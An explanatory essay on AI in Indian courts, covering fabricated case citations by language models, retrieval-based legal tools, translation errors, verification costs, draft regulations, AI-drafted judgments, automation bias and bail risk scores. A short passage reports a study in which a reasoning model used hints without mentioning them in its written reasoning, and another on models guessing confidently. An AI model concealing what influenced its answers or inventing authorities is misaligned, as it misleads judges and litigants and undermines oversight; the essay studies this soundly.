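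It is hard to say how common fabricated judgments are in India. The largest public list of such cases worldwide, kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, contained more than 500 decisions by the end of 2025, but it includes only fakes that somebody caught and a court then mentioned. The Vijayawada order came to light because the losing side's lawyer looked for the judgments, and the Mumbai one went unnoticed for well over a year, through a full appeal. India's draft Regulations provide for an AI Incident Database, which would produce better figures if courts reported their own mistakes to it.

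### How a model invents a citation

The Supreme Court declined to examine the causes of these errors, leaving them to "the engineers and scientists". It compared fake precedents to methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984. The basic mechanism behind the errors is fairly simple, though, and explains why some fakes are much harder to catch than others.

An Indian case reference has a rigid form, consisting of two party names, a year in brackets, a volume number, the initials of a law report (usually SCC, for Supreme Court Cases) and a page number. A language model predicts the reference a small piece at a time. If a famous judgment appeared hundreds of times in the training text, the model will usually reproduce the correct numbers because they are by far the likeliest. On an obscure point about advocate commissioners, the model may have no particular judgment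 to reproduce, but it still follows the form and fills in typical names and numbers.

The first of the Vijayawada references, Subramani v. M. Natarajan (2013) 14 SCC 95, looks like a product of this process, in which a model working from memory never looks anything up. Both names are common in South India, and the year, volume and page are all plausible, but no judgment matches the combination.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI, gave a statistical reason to expect such errors with rare facts. If a fifth of the facts of some kind appear only once in the training text, a model should get at least about a fifth of them wrong just after that training. Most judgments are seldom cited, so their volume and page numbers are often rare facts. The paper also argued that the usual tests of AI models encourage guessing, because a lucky guess earns a mark and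 "I don't know" earns nothing.

Models invent passages in the same way. A model's training data may well include a judgment's name and subject many times but its full text only once or twice. When a user asks for the paragraph that supports a proposition, the model can write a few sentences in the style of the Supreme Court that match just what the user hoped to find.

A fabricated passage attributed to a real judgment is harder to catch than an invented case. Most people check a reference by searching for it in a database, and when they find a real judgment with the right parties and year, they will be inclined to stop there. To expose the fake, they must look for the words in the judgment itself. If the words are missing, there may be an innocent explanation, since law reports sometimes number paragraphs differently and the lawyer may have paraphrased. Confirming that a long judgment never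 makes a particular point can mean reading all of it.

The mistake can also spread. The NCLT's order was genuine, and the appellate tribunal repeated its citations. If nobody had noticed, lawyers could have cited either decision in good faith, and anyone checking would have found that the decision existed.

### What a legal database changes

Tools built for lawyers usually add a step called retrieval. The software searches a database of real judgments for passages relevant to the question, then gives them to the language model with instructions to answer from them and cite them. If the software also links every citation to a record in the database, wholly invented cases should be rare.

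Errors remain, because the search may return the wrong passages or miss a later ruling that overturned the one it found. The model may also misread a passage, for instance by attributing a lawyer's argument to the court that rejected it. In these cases the link works and the judgment is real, so the answer looks more trustworthy than it is. A database that contained the NCLT's order could even return the order's invented paragraphs as search results.

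*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025), the best-known measurement of such tools, tested commercial research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on about 200 questions of American law. It counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. Depending on the product, between 17% and 33% of answers failed, compared with 43% for GPT-4 working without a legal database. Retrieval therefore reduced errors considerably but fell well short of eliminating them. The tests date from 2024, and models have improved so much since then that the percentages are no guide to current products. An Indian court would also want figures for Indian judgments, ideally with separate rates for invented cases, invented quotations and misread rulings.

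Ordinary software can catch some of these errors without AI. A program can look up each reference, compare the party names and search the judgment for the quoted words. Such a program would have flagged all six citations in the NCLT's order. It cannot determine whether a real passage supports the point it is cited for, so a person still has to read the passage.

Another option is to stop the tool from suggesting cases at all. England's solicitors' regulator approved an AI-driven law firm, Garfield, in 2025. The Supreme Court quotes the regulator's explanation that Garfield's system "will not be able to propose relevant case law", which the regulator considered a high-risk area. Garfield recovers unpaid debts, which seldom requires much case law, but a judge writing on a disputed point of insolvency law could hardly use a research tool with that restriction.

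### Translation

Chandrachud compared an unchecked translation to a rumour, Jagran reported, and the comparison fits the legal status of translations. The Supreme Court and the High Courts generally work in English, and the English text of a Supreme Court judgment is the authoritative one. A Hindi or Telugu version is only for information. An error in it doesn't change the judgment, but a litigant who reads no English will believe something false about their own case and have no easy way of finding out.

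Since 2019, the Supreme Court has had translation software called SUVAS, short for Supreme Court Vidhik Anuvaad Software ("vidhik anuvaad" is Hindi for "legal translation"). It translates between English and a range of Indian languages, and translators are supposed to correct its drafts before a court publishes them. High Courts run similar programmes. The High Court of Andhra Pradesh's *Annual Report 2025* records 1,875 judgments translated into Telugu with AI tools and the help of advocates. An error rate, such as the number of corrections per page, would show better than this total how much the advocates' checking matters.

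*‘Leave granted’ became ‘Chutti swikriti’* (Thyagarajan and Joshi, 2026) reports an example from KV Viswanathan, a sitting Supreme Court judge. The Supreme Court writes "leave granted" to give a party permission to appeal, but an AI tool translated the phrase into Hindi as "chutti swikriti", which roughly means "holiday approved".

That mistake is easy to spot for someone who knows both Hindi and the legal phrase. People who don't often check a translation by translating it back into the original language and comparing the two. That check could fail here, because "chutti" can also mean leave from work, so the Hindi might come back into English as "leave approved". A fixed glossary of legal terms would prevent this error, but it would help less with a translation that reads fluently and confuses which party must pay.

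Errors in translation into English are a different risk, and they can change the outcome of a case. Witness statements, contracts and police records are often in a regional language, and a High Court judge from another state may read them only in translation. The July ruling on fake precedents would not cover these errors, because a mistranslated contract is not a fabricated judgment. The party affected would therefore have to show on appeal that the error mattered.

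### What checking costs

Verifying every AI output, as Chandrachud asked, may use up the time the tool saves. Suppose a judge needs 90 minutes to research a point by hand, while an AI tool produces a note citing ten authorities in five minutes. For each authority, the judge needs one minute to look it up and six more to read the relevant passage in context. The judge then spends 75 minutes in all and saves only 15.

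On the same invented figures, the judge could save more time in two ways. Looking up only the references takes 15 minutes, but would have missed the two correctly cited cases with invented paragraphs in the Mumbai order. Asking for the four strongest authorities and reading them all properly takes 33 minutes. Since checking time grows with the number of authorities, a tool that offers fewer of them may be more useful to a careful judge.

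The objection also overstates how much work checking adds. Judges were always supposed to read a precedent before relying on it, so much of the checking is not new, although the software has made it easier to skip. The software can save the time spent finding the right judgments. Translations are different because a proper check means reading both texts in full, and the time saved depends on how much faster a translator can correct a draft than write one.

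It is harder to decide who should check what lawyers file. The Supreme Court observed that courts implicitly trust advocates on precedents, and asked readers to "imagine the hardship" if judges had to authenticate every judgment cited. It therefore holds advocates responsible and punishes failures. A less burdensome addition would be for lawyers to link each authority to an official database, so that the registry's software could look it up before the hearing. The October compilation suggests that filing a bundle of judgments is little proof that they are genuine.

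A ban on using AI for research would remove the need for these checks only if people obeyed it. Hindustan Times' *Ban on AI neither practicable nor wise, says CJI Surya Kant* (2026) reports that, a week before Chandrachud's speech, the Chief Justice warned that a ban would drive the tools underground, where institutions could do little to guide or examine their use. He added that a fluent and convincing answer may not be accurate. The Vijayawada case supports his warning about a ban, since the High Court learned what had gone wrong because the judge felt able to admit to using AI.

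### Regulation 8(3)

The Supreme Court's draft Regulations ask for less checking than Chandrachud does. Under regulation 8(3), published in the notice Supreme Court of India's *Extension of time for submission of views/comments* (2026), any AI output used in a court is only advisory, and officers must take "reasonable care" to verify it before they use it. Two exceptions follow:

- The officer responsible for using the tool may dispense with verification "for reasons to be recorded in writing".
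- Tools used exclusively for administrative functions need no case-by-case verification once the AI Secretariat, the body that would support each court's AI committee, has certified them as reliable.

The exception for certified tools is easy to defend, because there is little to gain from having a clerk recalculate court fees by hand when a program has computed them correctly many times. Much depends on what "established reliability" means, and regulation 8(3) gives no error rate or test for it. The draft classes the recording of evidence as an adjudicatory function, so software that transcribes testimony could not qualify for the exception. The definitions of adjudicatory and administrative functions include neither translation nor legal research. A translation tool might qualify if a court used it only for routine notices, but not if the court also used it for evidence.

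The power to dispense with verification is much harder to justify. The draft does not list acceptable reasons or exclude judicial work, so on its face a judge could write that a matter was urgent and then rely on unchecked citations. This is hard to reconcile with the draft's own definition of human-in-the-loop, which makes human review "mandatory", or with the July ruling, which came a month after the draft. If a judge properly recorded a reason for not checking and then cited one imaginary case, the judge would have complied with regulation 8(3), but the Supreme Court would regard the decision as no decision at all.

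Regulation 8(1) offers some protection, because it prevents officers from blaming a hallucination for a palpably wrong decision. But it applies after the litigant has already lost. Other parts of the draft are stricter. In a commentary published on the legal directory Chambers, a law firm interprets regulation 19, which lists permitted uses, as requiring human verification for all of them, including translation and research. If that reading is right, the two regulations conflict. The draft also requires anyone filing AI-generated content in court to disclose its origin and put it through a central verification mechanism. A litigant therefore could not waive a check that the judge hearing the case could waive for the court's own research.

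The simplest fix would be to make the waiver inapplicable to anything a court cites or quotes as law. Looking up a reference takes about a minute, and it is hard to think of a good reason to record for skipping it.

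## A human judge decides and signs

Chandrachud's first test is that "the decision and the reasons for it must belong to the judge," according to Prokerala. Checking citations keeps invented law out of a judgment, but a judge could verify every citation in an AI-written order without deciding the case. The signature matters because it signals that a judge has worked out the result. A judge who signs a correct order but cannot explain how it follows from the evidence fails the test.

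### Four ways to divide the work

Judges who seem to disagree about AI in decision-making are sometimes talking about different arrangements:

| Arrangement | How it works | Example | First test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides alone | Software issues an order that no judge reviews | A program refuses a request for an early hearing, with no way to reach a judge | Fails |
| AI decides subject to appeal | The order takes effect unless a party goes to a judge | Chandrachud's 2025 idea of an instant AI award for motor accident victims | Fails on a plain reading |
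| AI proposes, judge approves | A tool drafts the order, and the judge signs, edits or rejects it | An AI draft of a judgment | Depends on what the judge does before signing |
| AI supplies material | A tool finds facts and precedents, and the judge works out the result | SUPACE, a Supreme Court research tool | Passes |

SUPACE retrieves facts from the documents that litigants submit and finds relevant case law. Only the Delhi and Bombay High Courts use it, and only in criminal matters, according to SCC Online. Even a tool like this would in effect be recommending a conviction if it returned ten precedents that all favoured the prosecution.

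Courts used machines to make decisions, subject to a judge's review, before modern AI. German courts have for decades used computers to issue payment orders against debtors without examining whether the creditor's claim is justified. A debtor who sends back an objection gets ordinary court proceedings. The system is tolerable because objecting is easy. In India, an appeal usually means hiring a lawyer and waiting, perhaps for years, so a right to appeal a machine's order would protect people much less.

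### The accountability argument

Prokerala reports two reasons for the first test. A language model cannot be held accountable through appellate scrutiny, and it does not carry the constitutional responsibility that judges do. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. A court's decision binds people because an accountable office-holder made it and gave reasons that a higher court can examine.
2. A language model holds no such office and cannot answer for its reasons on appeal.
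3. Therefore a language model may not decide cases.

The first premise has good support in Indian law. In *Gullapalli Nageswara Rao v. Andhra Pradesh State Road Transport Corporation* (1959), a department secretary heard objections to a plan to nationalise bus routes, and the chief minister then ruled on them. The Supreme Court quashed the decision, reasoning that a hearing is an empty formality if one person hears and another decides. The same objection applies to a judge who hears both sides and then signs what a program has produced from the case file.

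But judges are less accountable than the premise suggests. A judge whose order is reversed usually suffers no penalty, and the Judges (Protection) Act 1985 shields judges from lawsuits and prosecution over their judicial acts. They can be removed for misconduct, but normally not for an honest mistake. They also don't have to explain their orders on appeal, because the higher court reads the order and hears the parties' lawyers. The Vijayawada case was unusual because the High Court asked the trial judge to explain her fake citations.

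This makes the second premise easier to attack. If appeal courts examine the order and not its writer, they can examine an AI-drafted order like any other. They can check whether it states the law correctly, deals with each argument and fits the evidence, and set it aside if not. Supporters of AI courts could add that corrections would spread faster. After one ruling against a model's reading of a statute, its developer could fix the mistake in every court using the model, whereas thousands of human judges would each have to read the ruling.

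That reply works for the orders people appeal, but many litigants cannot afford an appeal. A tenant in a small town often has to live with the first decision, and the main protection is that judge's care. Judges are motivated to be careful by things that don't apply to a model, including reputation, promotion and the High Courts' disciplinary control over district judges. An appeal may also be less independent than it looks. The appellate tribunal in the Mumbai insolvency case repeated all six of the lower tribunal's bad citations, and two courts that used the same model could share a mistake even more easily.

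The argument is therefore strong against AI that decides alone and fairly strong against AI that decides subject to appeal. It is weak against a judge approving an AI draft, because an office-holder has then signed the order and will carry the responsibility. To object to that practice, Chandrachud needs his further requirement that the reasons be the judge's own, and it is hard to say what makes them so.

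In *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital* (2013), the Supreme Court of Canada reviewed a medical negligence judgment in which the trial judge had copied 321 of the 368 paragraphs almost word for word from the plaintiffs' submissions. The Court disapproved of the copying but held that it did not by itself invalidate the judgment. The test was whether a reasonable person would conclude that the judge had not put his mind to the issues. By that standard, a judge could adopt an AI draft after reading the file, checking the draft against it and correcting any errors.

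An AI draft is riskier to copy than a party's submissions, though. Judges know that the plaintiff's lawyer is partisan, and the defendant has had a chance to reply, but nobody has argued against a draft that only the judge has seen.

### Bagchi's AI courts

Justice Joymalya Bagchi set out a far more ambitious plan on 21 November 2026 at Dharmashastra National Law University in Jabalpur. He too started from the backlog, and argued that courts could not deliver timely justice with their present staff and buildings unless AI transformed how they work. Roy reports four proposals:

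- **Divorce by mutual consent.** AI courts would handle these cases around the clock, so that judges no longer spent time on "completely non-adjudicatory exercises".
- **Early hearings.** AI would deal with requests for an early date in the Supreme Court and High Courts. It would weigh pendency, the best time for disposal, age and other factors, such as whether a case involves women. Bagchi wanted this work "completely taken away from the human agency".
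- **Procedural directions.** AI would handle the filing of affidavits, extensions of time and the preparation of cases for hearing.
- **Predicted verdicts.** In cheque, land acquisition and commercial debt cases, judges would receive a predicted outcome before the lawyers argued. "Let the argument start from there," he said.

Bagchi also set limits. Kumar (2026), in *AI Can Handle Divorce Cases, SC Judge Makes an Interesting Proposal*, quotes him as wanting "AI-assisted adjudication and not AI-driven adjudication". Jagran reports that he would let AI into the courtroom but not into the judge's chair. The predicted verdicts fit these limits, since a judge would still decide the case, but early-hearing requests that no human handles are hard to reconcile with them. Kumar also describes a milder divorce proposal than Roy does, in which AI helps to manage routine procedures and a judge could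 still sign the decree.

Lawyers in the higher courts often ask for urgent dates orally, and a well-known advocate may get a more patient hearing than a junior one. The early-hearing proposal could make this fairer, because a program that applied published criteria would treat both alike. But its criteria could not anticipate every emergency, and a wrongly refused date can decide a case, for example if a building is demolished before the court hears the challenge. Whether the proposal fails the first test depends on whether choosing a date counts as a judicial decision. Either way, letting lawyers take a refusal to a judge quickly would remove most of the danger.

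Whether a procedural direction needs a judge depends on what it decides. Software can safely remind a party that an affidavit is due, but refusing an extension of time can decide who wins. In a commercial suit, the defendant has 30 days to file a written defence, and the court may allow up to 120 days if it records its reasons. A defendant who misses the final deadline loses the right to file one. A program that refused an extension without a judge would therefore fail the first test.

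Predicted verdicts formally pass the test but may influence the judge more than Bagchi's limits suggest. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich asked 167 American federal magistrate judges to set damages for a badly injured plaintiff. Some of the judges first had to rule on a clearly meritless motion claiming that the case was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. That irrelevant figure reduced the average award by 29%, from $1,249,000 among the other judges to $882,000 among those who ruled on the motion. A prediction from an official court program would seem much more relevant to a judge, so it may also affect the decision.

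Starting the argument from a prediction also shifts the burden of persuasion to the side predicted to lose. In cheque cases, the law already presumes that the cheque was for a genuine debt unless the accused proves otherwise. A predicted conviction would add a second presumption, which Parliament never enacted. If the judge saw the prediction only after recording a provisional view, much of this problem would be avoided. The prediction could then serve as a check on the judge's reasoning, but it would no longer shorten the argument, which was one of its attractions.

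### Whether an uncontested divorce needs a judge

Bagchi describes mutual-consent divorce as non-adjudicatory, which is plausible at first sight because both spouses want the same order and judges grant most such petitions without difficulty.

The Hindu Marriage Act, which governs most marriages in India, requires a judge to decide whether to grant a divorce even when both spouses agree to it. Under section 13B, the couple must have lived apart for at least a year and agreed that the marriage should end. They normally wait six months after filing and then ask the court to proceed. The court must hear them, make whatever inquiry it thinks fit, and satisfy itself that their statements are true. Section 23 also requires it to be satisfied that neither spouse's consent came from force, fraud or undue influence.

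*Sureshta Devi v. Om Prakash* (1991) shows why this matters. A couple filed a joint petition for divorce that would have looked consensual on the day the wife signed it. A week after the filing, she told the court that her husband had pressured her into it and had kept her from consulting her relatives. The Supreme Court held that either spouse may withdraw consent at any time before the decree.

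Software could check the dates, the marriage certificate and whether both spouses had confirmed the petition. It might also conduct separate video interviews. But deciding whether a frightened person has freely agreed means assessing credibility, which Andhrajyothy's account of the summit speech includes among the matters Chandrachud would keep from AI. A divorce court run entirely by AI would therefore fail the first test under the present statute.

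Parliament could change the statute. Couples in Japan can divorce by registering their agreement at a municipal office, and Brazil has allowed notaries to handle some consensual divorces since 2007. If India moved uncontested divorces to a registry, no court would decide them, so the first test would not apply. Someone would still need to check for coercion, but that person would not have to be a judge.

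Until then, AI could prepare the file at any hour and flag anything odd, and a judge could speak to the couple and sign. This would give up little of the speed Bagchi hoped for, because the six-month wait, unless a court waives it, is far longer than the hearing.

### Models against judges

AI has applied the law well in controlled experiments, which makes it harder to accept a rule that a human must decide.

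Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that 31 American federal judges had already decided in an experiment by Spamann and Klöhn. The case came from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The defendant, a general, had supported an army that committed crimes against civilians, and the legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he specifically directed his help towards those crimes. Spamann and Klöhn gave some participants a precedent that required such proof and others a precedent that did not. They also varied the defendant's character, which had no bearing on the legal question. He was either remorseful and later worked for reconciliation, or unrepentant and had ridiculed the tribunal.

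The defendant's character still influenced the judges. Spamann and Klöhn (2016) found that the share of judges who upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants, while the precedent had no detectable effect. GPT-4o applied the precedent and disregarded the defendant's character, much as law students had done in a repeat of the experiment.

Because few judges ever hear a war crimes appeal, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used a routine car accident case that Klerman and Spamann had put to 61 federal judges. A passenger had suffered $750,000 in non-economic damages, such as pain. Kansas law capped these at $250,000, Nebraska law had no cap, and the judge had to choose which law applied. Judges assigned to Wyoming had to apply the law of the state where the accident happened, which is a firm rule. Those assigned to South Dakota had a looser standard,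 under which they chose whichever state had the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The experimenters took this to be the state where both parties lived. Klerman and Spamann also varied the place of the accident and which party deserved more sympathy, making eight versions in all.

The judges chose the legally correct state 52% of the time, about the same as chance. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose it every time. Only older models without step-by-step reasoning did worse than the judges, and only slightly. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured the more sympathetic party this time.

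Posner and Saran note that a judge who reached the "wrong" answer may have been using the discretion South Dakota's standard allows, rather than making an error. They also mention the legal realists' view that judges sometimes depart from formal rules for good moral or practical reasons. If that is right, a model's strictness could endanger the rule of law.

The experiments were also far easier than an Indian trial because the facts were settled, the papers were complete, and the parties' lawyers had set out the arguments in writing. In a cheque or land case, the judge may spend most of the hearing working out who is telling the truth, which neither experiment tested. Another concern is that models often gave different answers to the same legal dispute in a 2025 study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, which Posner and Saran cite. For some models, this happened in up to half of the cases. The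 study used models from 2024, so its figures may well overstate the problem today.

Indian courts have sometimes argued for human judges on grounds of humanity, not accountability. The Blavatnik School of Government (2026) quotes one court's view that ChatGPT cannot replace "the humane element" in decision-making. In the war crimes experiment, the judges' sympathy for a remorseful man was humane, but it led to unequal treatment on a question where remorse was irrelevant. Mercy is easier to defend where the law gives the judge a choice, such as in sentencing.

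The judges' written reasons did not mention the defendant's character either, so an appeal court reading them would not have found the factor that seems to have mattered most. Models can also leave out what influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time. Requiring reasons is therefore an imperfect safeguard whether a judge or a model decides, but the High Court can at least question, transfer or discipline a human judge.

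Chandrachud's argument does not depend on models being inaccurate, so none of this refutes it, but it does suggest that his rule has a drawback. If a model applies a settled legal rule more reliably than the judge who reviews its draft, some of the judge's corrections will make the order worse.

### Whether a signature secures a human decision

The opposite danger is that the judge corrects too little. Mimansa Ambastha, an Indian lawyer who advises on AI, told DW that "the balance between assistance and deference can slip". Studies from other professions give some idea of how far it can slip.

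In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. All the radiologists could see the images and were free to disagree with the system. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

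People also miss what a machine leaves out. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored instruments in a simulated flight. When an automated aid failed to announce an event, students who had the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments. A judge reviewing an AI draft faces much the same task, and may not notice that the draft omits the tenant's best argument, because nothing on the page will look wrong.

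Neither experiment involved judges, and people do not always defer to algorithms. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even one who did worse. American judges have also frequently overridden bail scores. A judge embarrassed by a fake citation may distrust AI drafts for years and might start rejecting good drafts as well as bad ones, which is no more independent than accepting them all.

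India's caseload makes judges more likely to defer to AI drafts. Suppose a judge has four hours a day to review 60 drafts, or four minutes for each, and the model gets 2% of them wrong. On average, about one of the 60 will be wrong. After a few weeks of finding nothing in most files, many people would start to skim. A more accurate model would make bad drafts rarer, and the judge even less likely to look for them.

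Courts could test whether judges actually review AI drafts. They could record how often judges change the drafts and how long they spend on them, although an unusually low rate of changes might just mean the drafts were good. A more direct test would be to insert a few drafts with known errors and count how many of the errors judges catch, provided a safeguard kept those drafts from reaching the parties. Courts could also require judges to write down a provisional result and the main reason for it before opening the draft. This takes time, but it comes closest to what Chandrachud means by a decision that belongs to the judge.

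### Surya Kant and the draft Regulations

Chief Justice Surya Kant agrees with Chandrachud on the principle, though his wording has varied. At a seminar in Karnataka in March 2026, he said the last stage of a case, the pronouncement of judgment, "must remain firmly in human hands", as Rediff's *AI in Judiciary* (2026) reports. Taken alone, that would allow a judge to read out an AI's decision, but his later statements are broader. In August, he told a visiting German judge that AI "may augment judicial reasoning, but it cannot substitute judicial conscience", according to The New Indian Express's *AI can augment reasoning but cannot substitute judicial conscience* (2026). In Samarkand on 1 October, he said decision-making itself must always remain with the judge, as Webindia123's *AI can assist courts, but cannot replace judges* (2026) reports.

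He also warned, in London in June, against using AI to predict how mediations will end, according to Choudhury's *AI can assist mediation but can never replace a human mediator*. Prokerala's *AI can assist justice delivery, but cannot be decision-maker* (2026) reports that another Supreme Court judge, N.V. Anjaria, would use AI to find patterns across hundreds of cases but not to decide any one of them. Bagchi's predicted verdicts would make such patterns a starting point for individual cases.

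The draft that the Supreme Court of India published in June 2026 turns the principle into rules:

- **Regulation 3**, in its definition of human-in-the-loop, adds to mandatory review that final authority and accountability rest with a human at all times.
- **Regulation 4** keeps AI "strictly subservient" to human judgment and gives judicial officers exclusive ultimate authority over law, fact and justice.
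- **Regulation 8(1)** makes officers alone accountable for decisions they reach with AI's help.
- **Regulation 20(1)(b)** forbids any judgment, order or finding that rests on algorithmic decision-making alone or solely on AI-generated material.
- **Regulation 20(1)(c)** forbids AI to adjudicate or sentence without a human-in-the-loop. Its output on such questions is advisory, and a judge must evaluate it independently.

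These rules exclude AI that decides alone. They also exclude AI whose decisions can be appealed, because the machine's first order would already breach regulation 20. Granting a divorce is an adjudicatory function because it changes a person's status, so a judge would have to review every case in Bagchi's round-the-clock courts. Scheduling counts as administrative, and regulation 19 lists "docket prioritisation" among the permitted uses. AI could therefore rank early-hearing requests, but nominated officers would have to supervise and verify its work.

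The draft is more permissive than Chandrachud about AI-written text. The words "alone" and "solely" allow a judge to rely heavily on such text after evaluating it independently, and none of these clauses requires the reasons to be the judge's own. The Gujarat High Court's policy is stricter. It bars AI from adjudication, legal reasoning and drafting judgments, according to The Free Press Journal's *Using AI In The Courts*. This ban is easier to enforce than a duty to think independently, because a court can at least look for AI text. But it also prevents careful judges from using AI drafts that they would have checked thoroughly.

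Regulation 16(1) encourages courts to adopt AI but bars them from using it for "dispute-outcome prediction". The judges who run the system might be able to loosen that ban later, because it is outside regulation 20, whose prohibitions no authority may relax.

Enforcement is the weakest part. Under regulation 21, breaches of regulation 20 go to the court's AI Committee, which can suspend the system and order other remedial measures. The regulation does not specify what happens to an order that an AI tool effectively decided. The Supreme Court's July ruling voids decisions that rest on fabricated precedents, but it would not cover an AI-written order with genuine citations. The losing party would probably have to appeal, and would first have to find out that the judge had done little more than sign the order.

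## Bail and probability scores

Chandrachud's second test rules out AI-generated probability scores where personal liberty is at stake, even if the judge is free to ignore them. His main example is bail, because a judge deciding bail often has to estimate what the accused will do after release. In most of a court's work, he would let AI help as long as a judge decides.

Andhrajyothy's Telugu report gives a wider version of this test, which keeps AI out of bail and witness credibility altogether. In Business Standard's *AI can do boring work, decisions must belong to judges* (2026), a report from the news agency PTI, Chandrachud attributes much the same prohibitions to the Supreme Court's draft Regulations, so the Telugu report may wrongly present his description of the draft as his own demand. The narrower wording that Jha reports, which concerns scores, is therefore safer to use. Andhrajyothy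 does come close to giving a reason for the test, which is that judges must personally examine the allegations, the evidence and the individual's circumstances.

### How an Indian court decides bail

Article 21 of the Constitution forbids the state to deprive anyone of liberty except by a procedure set by law. Since 1978 the Supreme Court has held that this procedure must also be fair, just and reasonable. The law presumes an accused person innocent, so the state cannot jail someone before trial as punishment. It must have another reason, usually that release would endanger the trial or other people.

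The Bharatiya Nagarik Suraksha Sanhita (BNSS), which replaced the 1973 criminal procedure code in July 2024, sets out the procedure for bail. PRS Legislative Research's *Bhartiya Nagarik Suraksha (second) Sanhita Brief* notes that a person accused of a less serious, "bailable" offence has an absolute right to bail, so the court has no discretion. For other offences, a magistrate "may" grant bail, but must normally refuse it if there are reasonable grounds to believe the accused guilty of an offence punishable with death or life imprisonment (Indian Kanoon, *Section 480 in Bharatiya Nagarik Suraksha Sanhita, 2023*, 2023). The High Courts and sessions courts have wider powers.

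Where judges have discretion over bail, they consider a fairly settled set of factors. A Supreme Court judgment published by Supreme Court Cases lists the seriousness of the charge, the strength of the case on its face, and the likelihood that the accused will flee or tamper with evidence or witnesses. Judges can reduce a risk as well as estimate it, for example by taking the accused's passport, requiring a surety (someone who promises money if the accused disappears) or ordering weekly visits to a police station.

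Only flight and tampering require a prediction, and tampering would be very hard to score. A court knows when an accused person misses a hearing, but it seldom learns that a witness changed a statement because someone pressured them, so there would be few reliable past cases from which to calculate a rate of tampering.

Some statutes make bail much harder to get. Under section 43D(5) of the Unlawful Activities (Prevention) Act (UAPA), India's main anti-terrorism law, a court must refuse bail if the accusation appears true on the face of the police material. Under the money-laundering and narcotics laws, if the prosecutor opposes release, the accused generally has to satisfy the court that they are probably not guilty and are "not likely to commit any offence while on bail". Parliament therefore requires judges to make the kind of prediction that a risk score offers.

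In cases under these statutes, the dispute is often about how long someone has been in jail. LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Quarterly Digest 2026* (2026) describes a man in custody since June 2019 whose trial court had heard 34 of 248 witnesses. In 2021 the Supreme Court held in *Union of India v. K.A. Najeeb* that such delay can justify bail under Article 21 despite the UAPA, but its benches have since applied that ruling differently. Bhuyan (2026), in *Syed Iftikhar Andrabi versus National Investigation Agency, Jammu*, criticised smaller benches for "progressively hollowing out" the precedent of a larger one. Four days later, in the Supreme Court of India's *Tasleem Ahmed versus State Govt. of NCT of Delhi* (2026), the state's lawyer pointed to the same divergence. The Court has referred the question to a larger bench, according to Supreme Court Observer's *2026 Supreme Court mid-year review*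 (2026). A risk score could not settle that question, because it predicts what the accused will do, while the judges disagree about how much delay the Constitution allows.

The News Minute, citing official figures, reports that 371,440 of India's 511,542 prisoners (72.6%) were awaiting trial at the end of 2024, down from a peak of 77.1% in 2021. It also reports that about 1.5 million people awaiting trial left prison on bail during the year. Many therefore get out fairly quickly, but nearly 30,000 had been inside for more than three years, including over 9,000 for more than five.

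The BNSS has a remedy for long waits that involves no prediction. Under Indian Kanoon's *Section 479(1) in Bharatiya Nagarik Suraksha Sanhita, 2023* (2023), a court "shall" release someone who has been in custody for half of the maximum sentence for the alleged offence, or for a third of it if the person has never been convicted before. The rule excludes offences punishable with death or life imprisonment. In 2024 the authorities identified only 968 people as eligible under this provision and its predecessor, and released 627 of them. The minister who gave Parliament these numbers said the states had reported no specific reasons for the delay in releasing the others, according to Daily Excelsior's *India's prisons reach 112.7 pc occupancy in 2024*.

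### How a risk score works

Developers of a risk score start with past cases where a court released the accused, and record who missed court or was arrested again. They look for facts that were more common among those who did, such as an earlier missed hearing, and give each fact a weight. For a new defendant, the tool adds up the weights and converts the total into a category.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), one of the most widely used pretrial tools in the United States, is simple enough to work out by hand. The Arnold Foundation, an American philanthropy, developed it from about 750,000 cases and introduced it in 2013. It uses nine facts about the defendant's age, current charge and record, and requires no interview. One of its scales, for failure to appear, uses four items:

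| Recorded fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Another charge was pending at the time of the alleged offence | 1 |
| Any earlier conviction | 1 |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for two or more |
| A missed court date more than two years ago | 1 |

The total runs from 0 to 7, and a conversion table turns it into a category from 1 to 6. Someone with a pending charge, an old conviction and one missed hearing last year scores 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points, which puts them in category 4. Someone with none of these gets 0 points and goes into category 1. A second scale covers new arrests, and a separate flag marks a higher risk of violence. Each jurisdiction decides what to recommend for each combination, such as release with text reminders or release under supervision.

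A category can be given a probability only after someone counts how often people in it missed hearings. If 30 of every 100 released defendants in category 4 missed a hearing, the estimate for the next person in category 4 is 30%. The rate can differ between cities and change over time, for instance when a court starts sending reminders. The data also can't show whether people whom judges kept in jail would have come back to court.

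The second test is a precaution, since no Indian court is known to use a risk score for bail. The Blavatnik School of Government's list of court tools, as of March 2026, covers automated case handling, translation, summaries and legal research. To build a risk score, an Indian developer would first need records that link each accused person to earlier cases and missed hearings across courts.

The Indian police are closer than the courts to using probability scores. The Blavatnik School of Government lists predictive policing, the use of data to forecast crime, among the police's uses of AI. A prosecutor could cite a police assessment when objecting to bail, even if the court never bought any software.

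### The bail order that consulted ChatGPT

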